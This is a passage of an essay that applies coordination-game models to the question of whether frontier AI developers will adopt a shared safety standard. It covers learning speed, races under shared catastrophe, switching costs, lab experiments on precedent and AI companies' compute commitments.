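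Slow learning therefore helps a standard that starts with few followers and hurts one that starts with many. If λ₀ = 0.2, slow learners eventually adopt whenever θ is above 0.5, while developers who know θ from the start adopt only if it is above 0.8. If λ₀ = 0.75, slow learners keep the standard only if θ is above 0.5, while developers who know θ keep it whenever θ is above 0.25. Joint adoption would give developers a higher payoff in all of these cases.

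Conclusive evidence of danger may therefore fail to bring developers together. If θ turns out to be 0.6 and few developers follow the standard, each will infer from conclusive evidence that the others have no reason to change. They would need something other than evidence to get them all to adopt the standard at once. Once most developers had adopted it, the same evidence would be valuable because it would stop the standard from unravelling.

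In a conference abstract, Koh, Li and Uzui (2025) use "history independence" for the outcome of slow learning and "history dependence" for the outcome of fast learning. In *Research Statement*, Koh suggests that this distinction can reconcile two views of bank runs. The view that banks fail because their finances are weak fits depositors who learn slowly, while the view that depositors' fears can bring down a sound bank fits those who learn fast.

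### Why early evidence matters most

Proposition 1 compares patterns of learning by the resulting distance between the long-run threshold and c − 1/2. This distance grows or stays the same if starting adoption is further from one half, evidence is more accurate in every period, or the more accurate evidence comes earlier. Early evidence matters most because each threshold depends on the one before, and later evidence can't move the threshold back once it has moved.

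These comparisons affect the long-run outcome only under fast learning. Under slow learning, the threshold always reaches c − 1/2, so changing the evidence from any finite number of periods would not change what developers eventually do.

The accuracy of early evidence can matter more than whether learning is fast in the theorem's sense. The following cases all have c = 1, θ = 0.6 and λ₀ = 0.2.

| Evidence | Long-run threshold | Adoption at θ = 0.6 |
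|---|---|---|
| One test per period, standard deviation 1 | 0.5 | 84% by period 100, eventually everyone |
| First test has standard deviation 1, then precision doubles every period | 0.5005 | 99% by period 10, eventually everyone |
| First test has standard deviation 0.05, then precision doubles every period | 0.68 | Almost nobody at any time |
| θ known from period 1 | 0.8 | Nobody |

The second and third rows both show fast learning, but they have opposite outcomes. When the first test is inaccurate, the threshold falls almost to 0.5 before the evidence is good enough to freeze it. The theorem guarantees only that some values of θ give the outcome that is not risk-dominant, and here those are the values between 0.5 and 0.5005. At θ = 0.6, rapid improvement therefore only helps developers see that they are above the threshold, so they adopt the standard much sooner than slow learners do.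 When the first test is accurate, the threshold freezes at 0.68, which is above θ, so the standard never spreads.

Higher initial adoption can offset this. If 40% of developers adopt at the start instead of 20%, the threshold with the evidence in the third row is about 0.56, so everyone eventually adopts at θ = 0.6.

### Long waits and sudden switches

Proposition 3 describes how developers reach the risk-dominant action when each runs one test per period and all the tests are equally accurate. It applies when θ is between c − 1/2 and c − λ₀, so that their starting point and risk dominance favour different actions. If the tests are noisy enough, the adoption share changes only a little each period. If they are precise enough, nearly all developers take the action that is not risk-dominant for a long time, and then nearly all switch.

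Koh and colleagues illustrate this with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Applying the law of the threshold to these two values and two others gives the approximate times below, again for θ = 0.6 and λ₀ = 0.2.

| Standard deviation of each test | Half of developers adopt by period | 90% adopt by period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 165 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 250 | 255 |
| 0.001 | 22,400 | 22,400 |

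The wait is roughly inversely proportional to the variance of the test noise. Each step of the threshold is proportional to the spread, which is proportional to σ/√t, where σ is the standard deviation of that noise. Over T periods, the steps add up to a distance proportional to σ√T. The threshold must fall from 0.8 to 0.6 before most developers adopt, so T is proportional to 1/σ². The wait is about 0.022/σ², or 220 periods when σ = 0.01, compared with 250 in the full calculation.

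More precise tests delay the switch but don't make it slower. With σ = 0.01, adoption barely changes for about 245 periods, then rises from 1% to 99% in about 13. With σ = 0.001, the rise also takes about 13 periods, but the wait before it is 90 times as long.

More evidence can delay adoption. If developers each get one reading with a standard deviation of 0.01 and then learn nothing more, it takes about 30 periods for half of them to adopt. If they get an equally accurate reading every period, it takes about 250. Each new reading makes them more certain of θ, but also more certain that their rivals haven't adopted yet. In the table, adoption is fastest with moderately accurate tests. Most developers can learn from these tests that θ is above 0.5, but they remain uncertain enough about their rivals for the threshold to keep moving.

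A standard can collapse in the same way. With θ = 0.4, λ₀ = 0.75 and σ = 0.01, practically every developer follows the standard from period 1 for well over 150 periods, and then almost all of them abandon it around period 180. No accident or announcement causes this, so a long record of compliance would be weak evidence that a standard was secure. Koh and colleagues point out that such a sudden change can be part of a single equilibrium path, although economists often interpret it as a jump from one equilibrium to another, perhaps after public news.

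### The long run and a deadline

Theorem 1 is about what happens eventually, but developers and governments care about what happens before AI systems become much more dangerous. If each test has a standard deviation of 1 and a period is a month, it takes more than eight years for 84% of developers to adopt at θ = 0.6, or 25 years if a period is a quarter. With a standard deviation of 0.01 and monthly tests, hardly anyone adopts for 20 years.

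Slow learners with accurate evidence behave like fast learners until the switch comes. If developers had only 200 periods in which to act, those with σ = 0.01 would fail to adopt the standard at θ = 0.6, just as if they had known θ from the start. At θ = 0.4, if three-quarters of them followed the standard at first, they would keep it for most of the 200 periods. In the short run, then, starting adoption and the accuracy of early evidence are better guides to what developers do than the rate at which precision grows. The delay also matters when there is a deadline, because the length of a period determines how many steps the threshold can take before then. The dividing line in the theorem, however, is the same no matter how short the delay is.

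Evidence about frontier AI is probably closer to the noisy end of the range. The unit of θ is the extra value of the standard when everyone follows it, so a standard deviation of 0.01 would mean one period's tests could measure the payoff from adopting to within about a hundredth of that value. A developer is unlikely to estimate the benefits of safety practices that accurately from tests for dangerous capabilities and a few incidents. With a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts a gradual and incomplete change over any period developers are likely to plan for. After ten periods, 62% of them would follow the standard at θ = 0.6, and 38% would still follow it at θ = 0.4.

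## Whether evidence of danger makes the standard risk-dominant

Slow learning leads developers to the risk-dominant action, so it favours the safety standard only if θ is at least c − 1/2. The outcome therefore depends on the gap between θ and c, and danger can change both, although the working assumption has been that θ rises with the danger of frontier AI. Suppose θ = 0.4 and c = 1, and developers learn of a catastrophe that will cost each of them 0.3 whatever any of them does. Then θ falls to 0.1, c to 0.7 and the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, so staying is risk-dominant by the same margin as before. Evidence of danger favours the standard only if adopting would save the developer some of the loss.

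Evidence of danger plainly would make the standard risk-dominant if the accidents harm the developer itself, such as a failure that drives away its customers. For harm to outsiders, the answer depends largely on the law. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that other safety-critical industries have mandatory standards, enforcement and liability regimes, while comparable mechanisms for AI are "nascent or absent". A developer could therefore become convinced that its models endanger the public while its own θ hardly changes.

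The strongest objection to the working assumption is that a catastrophe large enough to destroy everyone, including the developers, may have no effect on the developers' choices. Such a catastrophe may therefore not solve this problem, even though it seems impossible for them to ignore.

### The argument that shared ruin cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy, the leader, pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

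leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose V = 100, I = 10, π = 0.5 and S = 0, so the winner takes everything. If D = 200, the leader expects −60 and the follower −100. If D = 2,000, they expect −960 and −1,000. Leading is better by 40 in both cases, so each player would rather deploy than let the other do so, even though deploying has a negative expected value. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". This region grows with D, because a worse catastrophe lowers the expected value of deploying but not its advantage over coming second.

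In Tan's account of nuclear deterrence, a country that refrains from a first strike survives, so the harm of nuclear war counts only against striking. A developer that holds back, however, is not protected from its rival's mistakes.

Danger can even speed up the race. If a player thinks its own system has a 0.6 probability of being safe and its rival's has a 0.5 probability, leading is worth an extra 0.1 × D to that player, or 20 when D = 200. Tan calls this the saviour premium. Players who are most worried about catastrophe and most confident in their own precautions therefore have the strongest reason to deploy first.

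The cancellation depends on what happens if a player holds back. Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, at the same level of safety. Some developers seem to see their choice this way. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. But the comparison leaves out the possibility that both players wait. In Tan's model, π rises with time spent on safety research, so a joint delay would make the eventual deployment safer.

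Tan argues in defence that the race is already under way and that the rival accelerates by default. In a 2025 study that Tan discusses, Abraham, Kavner and Moon considered developers that had not yet started racing, and found that mutual restraint becomes a stable equilibrium once the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

To add the missing option to the example, suppose that both players can hold back for good, which gives each of them zero, and that a coin toss decides who leads if both try to deploy.

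| Cost of catastrophe to each player (D) | Deploys alone | Holds back while the rival deploys | Both try to deploy | Both hold back | Better action at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | −25 | −5 | 0 | deploy |
| 100 | −10 | −50 | −30 | 0 | deploy |
| 200 | −60 | −100 | −80 | 0 | hold back |

At D = 50, deploying is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development has this structure if certain payoff conditions hold. The only equilibrium is then for both developers to deploy, so learning cannot move them to a different one. Above D = 80, joint restraint is also an equilibrium, and above D = 120 it is risk-dominant. Evidence of a shared catastrophe can therefore make restraint risk-dominant, provided that joint restraint is a real possibility.

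The objection is partly right, because a player that is sure its rival will deploy does better by trying to deploy as well, at every value of D. Even extreme values of D therefore don't make restraint the best choice regardless of what the rival does, so there is no region from which restraint could spread to other values. Everyone racing remains an equilibrium however bad the news is.

### When adopting changes the probability

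A safety standard also differs from a decision about who deploys first, because several developers have dangerous systems at once and each can cause its own disaster.

Suppose two developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both. Adopting the standard removes a developer's own 10%. This lowers the total chance of catastrophe from 19% to 10% if its rival stays with existing practice, and from 10% to zero if its rival adopts too. Both developers share the ruin, as in Tan's model, but here it doesn't cancel out when a developer compares adopting with not adopting, because adopting makes ruin less likely.

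| Chance that each developer causes a catastrophe if it stays | Reduction from adopting if the rival stays | Reduction from adopting if the rival adopts | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 points | 10 points | 9.5 points |
| 50% | 25 points | 50 points | 37.5 points |
| 90% | 9 points | 90 points | 49.5 points |

The cancellation returns in the last row. If a rival is 90% likely to cause a catastrophe anyway, a lone adopter achieves little, and its gain is no larger than when the danger was slight. In the developers' game, θ therefore rises with danger at first and then falls, while the extra value of the standard when others follow it keeps rising. Risk dominance depends on the average of the two cases, which rises throughout. For a fixed cost of adopting, more danger always strengthens the case for the standard when the rival is as likely to adopt as not, even where it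 weakens the case for adopting alone.

This example assumes that the standard works. If following it removed only a tenth of a developer's own risk, the gains would be about a tenth as large. A developer needs evidence that known precautions reduce the danger, as well as evidence that models are dangerous.

### A race in which each firm's speed affects the danger

Fudenberg and Koh give the fullest reply to the cancellation argument, because in their model a firm that slows down can change both the danger and its rival's behaviour. Two firms race at speeds from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. (This g is unrelated to the holdout's gain discussed earlier.) Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, disaster can strike both firms at any moment. The hazard, or the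 rate at which disaster strikes, rises with that firm's distance past the threshold.

A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, a firm that slows from racing to the speed of safety gains half a unit less capability per unit of time, which lowers its profit growth by 1.0. If its rival slows too, the rival also gains half a unit less, which restores 0.5 of the firm's profit growth and leaves a net loss of 0.5.

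These are the main theorem's two cutoffs, which in general form are (1 − g)α and (1 − g)(α − β). The theorem compares them with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold as valuable as it is under the actual, rising hazard.

- Below 0.5, universal racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of the kind studied has two level firms keeping pace with safety for good.
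- From 0.5 to 1.0, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1.0, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

"Pacing" here is a full plan. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and a firm that is ahead chooses when to slow down and wait for its rival. Once both are level at the safety threshold, they advance as fast as safety does.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. If the follower will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit flow by racing from the start, and 0.3396 by slowing until the follower catches up and then racing. The leader therefore races, because slowing would bring only a short period of safety and forfeit its lead.

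The result changes if the follower will slow down once it has caught up. By the same payoff formulas, the leader then gets 0.3699 for slowing. It still gets 0.3448 for racing on, because the follower then never catches up and keeps racing under either plan. The leader's choice closely resembles the choice between adopting and staying, because in both, one action has a fixed payoff and the other's payoff depends on what the rival does.

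| Effective hazard | Race on | Slow, and the rival races after catching up | Slow, and the rival paces after catching up | Chance of a pacing rival at which slowing breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.3636 | 0.3500 | 0.3699 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 0.3571 | 0.3464 | 0.3699 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 0.3448 | 0.3396 | 0.3699 | 17% |
| 1.0 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.3699 | 0% |

As the hazard rises, the leader needs less confidence that its rival will follow the standard before following it too. At an effective hazard of about 0.79, a 50% chance is enough. So the working assumption about evidence of danger holds for the leader.

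Evidence of danger gives the follower much less reason to slow down. The hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so the follower can't reduce it by slowing down unless the leader responds, and the danger cancels out of the follower's choice much as Tan describes. Fudenberg and Koh add that the follower has a reason to race, since falling further behind would make the leader less willing to wait. If AI competition is like this, alarming test results would give the company with the most advanced models a reason to slow down, but give the companies behind it little reason to respond.

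Other changes also favour pacing. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, to 0.25 and 0.5 at g = 3/4. More patient firms give more weight to the high hazards late in a race. Fudenberg and Koh's model counts only lost profits, and they note that firms that also cared about society's losses would pace in more cases.

### Why the three regions don't yet make a global game

The three regions look like those of a global game. If firms had private evidence about the hazard, they might therefore race when their estimates were below some point in the middle region and pace when they were above it. This is a conjecture, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have no private evidence about the hazard. They know how the hazard depends on capability and, in the main version, see everything that has happened.

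Above the upper cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh show only that universal racing is not an equilibrium. They do not show that a firm would choose restraint whatever its rival did. Even above this cutoff, a follower races under the pacing plan, and a leader races forever if safety is too far behind.

This setting also differs from that of the theorem on slow learning, because no single developer in Koh and colleagues' main model can influence the others, whereas the two firms here watch each other and can reward or punish. Under one of Fudenberg and Koh's conditions, permanent pacing survives because any departure would set off permanent racing. Neither model shows whether private doubts about the hazard would unsettle that arrangement.

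### How large the private incentive might be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar race. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and a lab that finishes sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize.

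| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common pace that is best for the labs jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common pace with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The danger doesn't cancel here, because each lab's speed adds to it. But a lab has less reason to slow down because it counts only its own loss, a third of the three labs' combined loss, and because it fears losing the prize. Gan measures the combined effect by adding up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if that lowers the total by at least 0.083, compared with 0.0025 for labs choosing a common pace. Of the 0.083, 0.0025 comes from impatience, 0.005 from ignoring the other labs' losses and 0.075 from the contest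 for the prize.

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for labs to race this fast, not that they will. If the contest were half as decisive, the labs would take about 29 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common pace would reduce it to about 4%.

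Under Gan's calibration, a lab also couldn't decide whether to slow down just from learning that the danger was greater than it had thought. Gan varies how much protection a month of safety research gives. If it gives a quarter less than in the main scenario, the probability of catastrophe at the original speed rises from 75% to 86%. The labs respond by racing as fast as the model allows, which raises the probability to 89%. They speed up because waiting has become less useful, and this outweighs the increase in danger. If safety research gives a quarter more protection, the labs also speed up, because there is less danger left for a delay to remove.

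Labs also wouldn't keep to the common pace once they had reached it, because each would gain by speeding up again. If one lab kept to it alone, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%. This is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to the developers' game. If this description is right, slow learning can't lead labs to the common pace, because that pace isn't an equilibrium. In Gan's model, however, labs choose only their speed, and the share of computing power devoted to safety is fixed at 5%. A standard for testing or security could still be worth keeping once others had adopted it, even if a standard for speed was not.

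### If the danger keeps changing

Even if danger does raise θ, the theorem treats θ as a fixed number that developers gradually discover, but the danger of frontier AI changes as new models replace old ones. Tests of last year's model provide some evidence about this year's, but less than they provided about last year's.

Suppose θ moves up or down at random by about 0.1 each period, and each developer runs one test per period with a standard deviation of 1. Because θ moves, new tests eventually only replace outdated information. Precision about the current θ levels off at about 10.5, as if a developer could never have more than ten or eleven useful tests, and the standard deviation of each developer's estimate of θ stays at about 0.31.

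Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case, because both halves require precision to grow without limit. In the nearest case that Koh and colleagues solve, developers get a single reading at the start and learn nothing afterwards. The adoption threshold still reaches c − 1/2, because the developers remain unsure of one another. But some developers never take the risk-dominant action, because nothing corrects their mistaken estimates of θ.

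By analogy, when θ keeps changing, the threshold should settle near c − 1/2 and adoption should stay incomplete. With c = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.31, about 63% of developers would follow the standard when θ is 0.6, and about 37% when it is 0.4. Some would switch back and forth as their estimates changed. A new generation of models could also restart a process that accurate evidence had stopped, because developers that had been certain of one another's views would become unsure again.

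This argument rests on an imperfect analogy, not a theorem. When θ moves, every developer's older tests mislead in the same direction, so the developers' errors become correlated. If each generation is more dangerous than the last and θ rises by 0.01 a period, developers that don't expect the trend will underestimate θ by about 0.1 on average. At a true θ of 0.6, their estimates would centre on 0.5, and only half of them would adopt the standard. A developer's recent history would also matter. If its estimate had just risen to the threshold, it would suspect that its rivals' estimates had been lower a period ago, and so would expect fewer than half of them to have adopted.

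## Sunk costs, switching costs and delay

A safety standard can be risk-dominant and still spread slowly because developers find it hard to leave existing practice. People often call this inertia, a word that covers three different things: money a developer has already spent, the cost of changing what it does, and the delay before others' actions affect its payoff. Koh and colleagues' model includes only the delay.

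### Money already spent

A rational developer ignores sunk costs, because money it can't recover is gone whether it adopts the standard or stays with existing practice. For example, with c = 1, θ = 0.6 and half of the others adopting, adopting is worth 1.1 and staying is worth 1. If the developer has already spent 0.5, both values fall by 0.5 and adopting is still better by 0.1.

Past spending matters if it changes future costs. Suppose existing practice requires a data centre that costs 0.3 per period and would be useless under the standard. For a developer that hasn't yet paid for it, staying is worth 0.7, so the risk-dominance threshold is 0.2. Once the developer has paid, staying is worth 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Past spending on safety staff and testing equipment has the opposite effect, because it lowers the remaining cost of the standard, which raises θ.

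### A cost of switching

A switching cost k, incurred when a developer moves from existing practice to the standard, would make adoption less likely. If the developer expects half of the others to adopt, adopting is worth θ + 1/2 − k and staying is worth c, so it would adopt only if θ is at least c + k − 1/2. With c = 1 and k = 0.2, this threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A developer with θ = 0.6 would then stay with existing practice, because adopting is worth 0.9 and staying is worth 1.

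If leaving the standard also carries a switching cost of 0.2, a developer that already follows it will continue as long as θ is at least 0.3. When θ is between 0.3 and 0.7, developers that think half of the others will adopt keep doing what they did before. At θ = 0.4, a switching cost might therefore preserve a standard that three-quarters of developers follow and that slow learning would otherwise destroy.

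Here k is compared with the payoff from a single period. A one-off cost of 2 comes to 0.2 per period if the developer expects to use the standard for ten periods, but 0.02 if it expects to use it for a hundred. Switching costs are therefore a bigger obstacle for developers that expect the rules or the technology to change soon.

This calculation isn't a result from Koh and colleagues, and it doesn't solve the full game, in which beliefs and adoption change together. With a switching cost, a developer would have to look ahead, because its action today would affect its costs tomorrow. The law of the threshold, which treats each period separately, would no longer apply.

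Koh and colleagues offer one interpretation of their model that involves switching costs. Each generation of players chooses once, plays against the previous generation, and then keeps the same action when the next generation arrives, because changing it would be costly. A developer might similarly settle its safety practices when it starts work on a new model and keep them for as long as that model is in use. In that case, the switching cost causes the delay but doesn't raise the threshold for adopting the standard.

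### What happens as the delay shrinks

Even a short delay can determine whether a standard spreads. In their first appendix, Koh and colleagues test this by dividing each period into n shorter ones and making each reading less precise, so that a developer knows as much on any given date as it did before. However large n is, the boundary between slow and fast learning is still the square of time.

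With no delay, the boundary disappears. A developer's payoff then depends on what the others are doing at the same moment, and the threshold is c − 1/2 however fast developers learn. The two results are compatible because, as the delay shrinks, fast learning preserves the starting point over a smaller range of θ. We can see this by applying the law of the threshold to two earlier cases, both with c = 1, θ = 0.6 and λ₀ = 0.2, with a month as the original period. In the slow case, each month's evidence has a standard deviation of 0.01. In the fast case, the first month's evidence has a standard deviation of 0.05, and total precision then doubles every month.

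| Delay | Slow learning: months until half of developers adopt | Fast learning: long-run threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 250 | 0.68 |
| Half a month | 67 | 0.59 |
| A quarter of a month | 18 | 0.52 |

Halving the one-month delay cuts the wait under slow learning to roughly a quarter of its length, because the threshold moves twice as many steps per month and developers are less sure of one another at each step. Under fast learning, halving the delay brings the final threshold below 0.6, so every developer eventually adopts the standard, whereas almost none do with a one-month delay.

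According to Koh and colleagues, the outcome depends on how fast developers learn relative to the delay before a new member makes the standard more valuable. If the value rises as soon as another developer joins, perhaps because they start sharing incident reports, the standard can spread even from a poor starting position. If the benefits depend on training auditors and earning the public's trust, which may take a year or more, developers with accurate evidence could be stuck for a long time.

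### When developers can rarely switch

Other economists have studied games in which changing course is difficult, and they reach different conclusions. Koh and colleagues describe a model published by David Frankel and Ady Pauzner in 2000 as the conceptual opposite of their own. In that model, payoffs drift randomly and everyone can see them, but each player can change its action only at rare, random moments. Because a player will be stuck with its choice for a while, it has to predict what others will do, whereas a player in the slow-learning model has to estimate what others have already done.

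Because payoffs drift randomly, there is only one equilibrium. Payoffs could eventually reach a level at which adopting is best whatever others do, or one at which not adopting is best. Near the first level, a player adopts because it expects the players who can switch next to adopt. Near the second, it doesn't adopt, for the same kind of reason. Repeating this reasoning from both ends determines what players do in between, as in a global game. As chances to switch become more frequent, players end up choosing the risk-dominant action.

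In this model, shocks to payoffs that everyone can see leave only one equilibrium, as private errors do in a global game. Without the shocks, there would still be several equilibria, even if players rarely had a chance to switch. The speed of learning doesn't matter because players have no private information to learn. If the danger of frontier AI changes unpredictably and every developer can see it change, the model gives a reason to expect the risk-dominant action even where the theorem on slow learning doesn't apply. But much of the evidence about that danger is private.

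### When joining is permanent

Permanent commitments can lead to a better outcome than the risk-dominant one. In *Efficient Dynamic Coordination with Individual Learning*, Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart (2007) studied two players who can each invest once in a joint project, in any of a fixed number of rounds. As in the slow-learning model, the players receive private readings with independent errors, learn θ more accurately over time, and don't see each other's choices.

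The project fails if θ is 0 or less and succeeds if it is 1 or more. If θ is between 0 and 1, the project succeeds only if both players have invested by the final round, though not necessarily in the same round. Waiting lets a player learn more, but it shrinks the eventual gain or loss.

Suppose a player who invests gains 1 if the project succeeds and loses 2 if it fails, and both amounts shrink by 10% with each round of waiting. A player should then invest immediately if it is more than about 97% sure of success, and should wait if it is less than about 67% sure. If the project required both players to invest in the final round, a player at the threshold would give the other only a 50% chance of investing, which is too low to justify investing. With accurate evidence, the project would then almost always fail for any θ below 1. If the players can invest in different rounds, it almost always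 succeeds for any θ above 0, given enough rounds. If the evidence is accurate from the start, they also invest without delay.

A player with doubts can wait for more evidence, and its partner only has to believe that it will become confident eventually. In the slow-learning model, a developer with doubts leaves the standard, which makes the standard less valuable to the others in the next period. The outcome is better when players can wait because their payoffs depend on whether both have invested by the end. Investments are permanent, so neither player has to worry that the other will withdraw.

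Some safety measures resemble such a project. If each developer pays once towards a shared testing laboratory, it hardly matters if one pays in March and another in October. This favours building shared institutions before asking developers to follow practices that they could abandon at any time. However, Dasgupta and colleagues consider only two players, and their result requires many rounds, so it is less reassuring if the laboratory has to be ready before the next generation of models.

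### When nobody wants to go first

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied a closer analogue of a safety standard in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). They asked whether an industry could stay with an old technical standard even though every firm would prefer a new one, and found that this could not happen if the firms had the same preferences and complete information about one another.

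The reasoning also applies to the developers' game at θ = 0.4. Suppose one developer adopts first, and its rival sees this and knows that the move is permanent. The rival then gets 1.4 from adopting and 1 from staying with existing practice, so it adopts. The first developer can therefore adopt safely, even though existing practice is risk-dominant. Dasgupta and colleagues mention a related finding by Douglas Gale, in which players who see one another's past actions avoid wasteful delay when the periods are very short.

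In Farrell and Saloner's model, firms can get stuck with the old standard if each is unsure how much the other would gain from the new one. A very keen firm switches immediately, while a moderately keen one switches only if the other goes first. If both are moderately keen, neither switches. A developer with θ = 0.4 still needs to be at least 60% confident that its rival will follow, and its rival may be making the same calculation.

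Two firms can be caught in this trap even when each is sure that it would be better off with the new standard. Better evidence about AI's dangers would therefore do little to help developers that are uncertain about each other's commercial interests. Farrell and Saloner found that communication can help firms that both want to switch but can make matters worse when their preferences differ.

Learning from past outcomes can also keep players where they are. In *Learning and Hysteresis in a Dynamic Coordination Game* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2011), players don't know one another's investment costs, but they see whether enough players invested in earlier periods. If enough did, they infer that others' costs are low and expect more investment; if not, they infer that costs are high and expect less. Developers might interpret years of weak cooperation as evidence that their rivals don't want a standard,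 when each had only been waiting for the others.

### Groups that keep their first outcome

Experiments show that a group's starting point can persist even when everyone would gain from leaving it. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) analyses a 1991 study by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil. Participants in groups of nine each chose an effort from 1 to 7, usually for ten periods. They knew the payoffs, couldn't communicate, and learned the group's median effort after every period.

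In the main version, a subject who chose effort x when the median was M received 0.1M − 0.05(M − x)² + 0.6 dollars. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30 per period, compared with $1.00 if everyone chose 4. But a subject who chose 7 when the median was 4 earned only $0.55. Every group converged to its first-period median, which was usually below 7. Crawford notes that in two of the three versions, everyone choosing 7 was the risk-dominant equilibrium as well as the best one, so neither criterion accounts for the groups that settled lower.

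This result fits Koh and colleagues' theory, which predicts that history matters when players know θ from the start. The subjects were uncertain only about one another, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when people slowly learn the payoffs. Koh and colleagues also cite an experiment on coordination games in which 96% of choices were the best response, judged only by immediate payoffs. This supports their assumption that players don't look far ahead.

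Whether a group sticks with its early choices depends on the rules of the game. When everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort in a group of 14 to 16, choices drifted towards 1, the lowest level, even though many subjects had started higher. A good start would therefore do little to protect a safety standard that any single developer could ruin.

In another version, Van Huyck and colleagues had 18 subjects bid in each period for nine places in the median game. In all eight groups, bidding raised the price until players could earn it back only if everyone chose 7, and within three to five periods everyone did. Six groups that played the same game without an auction all settled on worse outcomes. The auction selected the most optimistic subjects, but Crawford argues that this alone doesn't explain the size of the improvement. By paying a high price, bidders also showed that they expected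 others to cooperate. A visible cost of joining a safety standard might likewise reassure developers about one another, although the switching-cost calculation treats it only as an obstacle.

These experiments may exaggerate the effect of precedent, because cautious people are likely to both start and continue badly. Al-Ubaydli (2009), in *How large looms the ghost of the past?*, separated the effect of precedent from that of caution by choosing some groups' starting points at random. Subjects could take a guaranteed $3 or choose an action that paid $5 if the median player also chose it and $1 otherwise. Groups of seven played two periods, and then subgroups of three played a final one. In some groups, four of the seven players were computers that all made the same randomly chosen move and dropped out before the final period.

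| Outcome before the final period | All-human groups that kept it | Groups with computers that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Good (median player chose the $5 action) | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| Bad (median player took the certain $3) | 6 of 6 | 3 of 10 |

All the good precedents lasted, but most of the randomly imposed bad ones did not. Al-Ubaydli concludes that earlier studies overestimated the effect of precedent, and finds that subjects who chose the certain $3 in the first period were more risk-averse on average.

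I don't think this settles how strong precedent would be among developers. The subjects knew that computers had caused the bad outcome and that those computers had left, so they could infer little from it about the people who remained. In an all-human group, a bad outcome was evidence about the other players. If an outside obstacle, such as antitrust law, has kept developers from adopting a standard, removing it might free them as easily as removing the computers freed these subjects. But if developers have failed because they doubt one another, past failure will be harder to overcome.

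### What developers have committed to pay

AI developers have signed very large contracts for computing power, which might seem to lock them into existing practice. Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in future commitments in a filing on 2 November 2026, ahead of its stock market listing. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $69.8 billion of this is due within twelve months of 30 September, about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The total had risen to $900.9 billion by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

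Some of this money is more firmly committed than the rest. About $213.8 billion of the original total is in agreements that include termination rights or depend on conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise finance. But *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total, whether or not it uses the capacity.

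A contract's size is also a poor guide to the cost of leaving it. According to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, or about $45 billion in all. But either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so leaving would cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion in further payments.

None of these totals is the switching cost k. If Anthropic must pay Google whether it adopts a standard or stays with existing practice, the payment reduces both payoffs equally and cancels out, like money already spent. Depending on what the standard requires, Anthropic could lose income it would otherwise have earned from the computing power.

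A standard for security, testing and incident reports would leave most of a developer's computing capacity available for its planned uses. Requiring the developer to use 5% of its computing power for safety tests would divert capacity worth about $3.5 billion a year at Anthropic's current rate of commitments. This cost recurs, so it lowers θ rather than counting as a switching cost. A standard that halted the training of more capable models could keep much more capacity from its planned use. The developer could still use some of it to serve customers with existing models, or perhaps rent it to others, and would lose only the difference in value between the planned and new uses.

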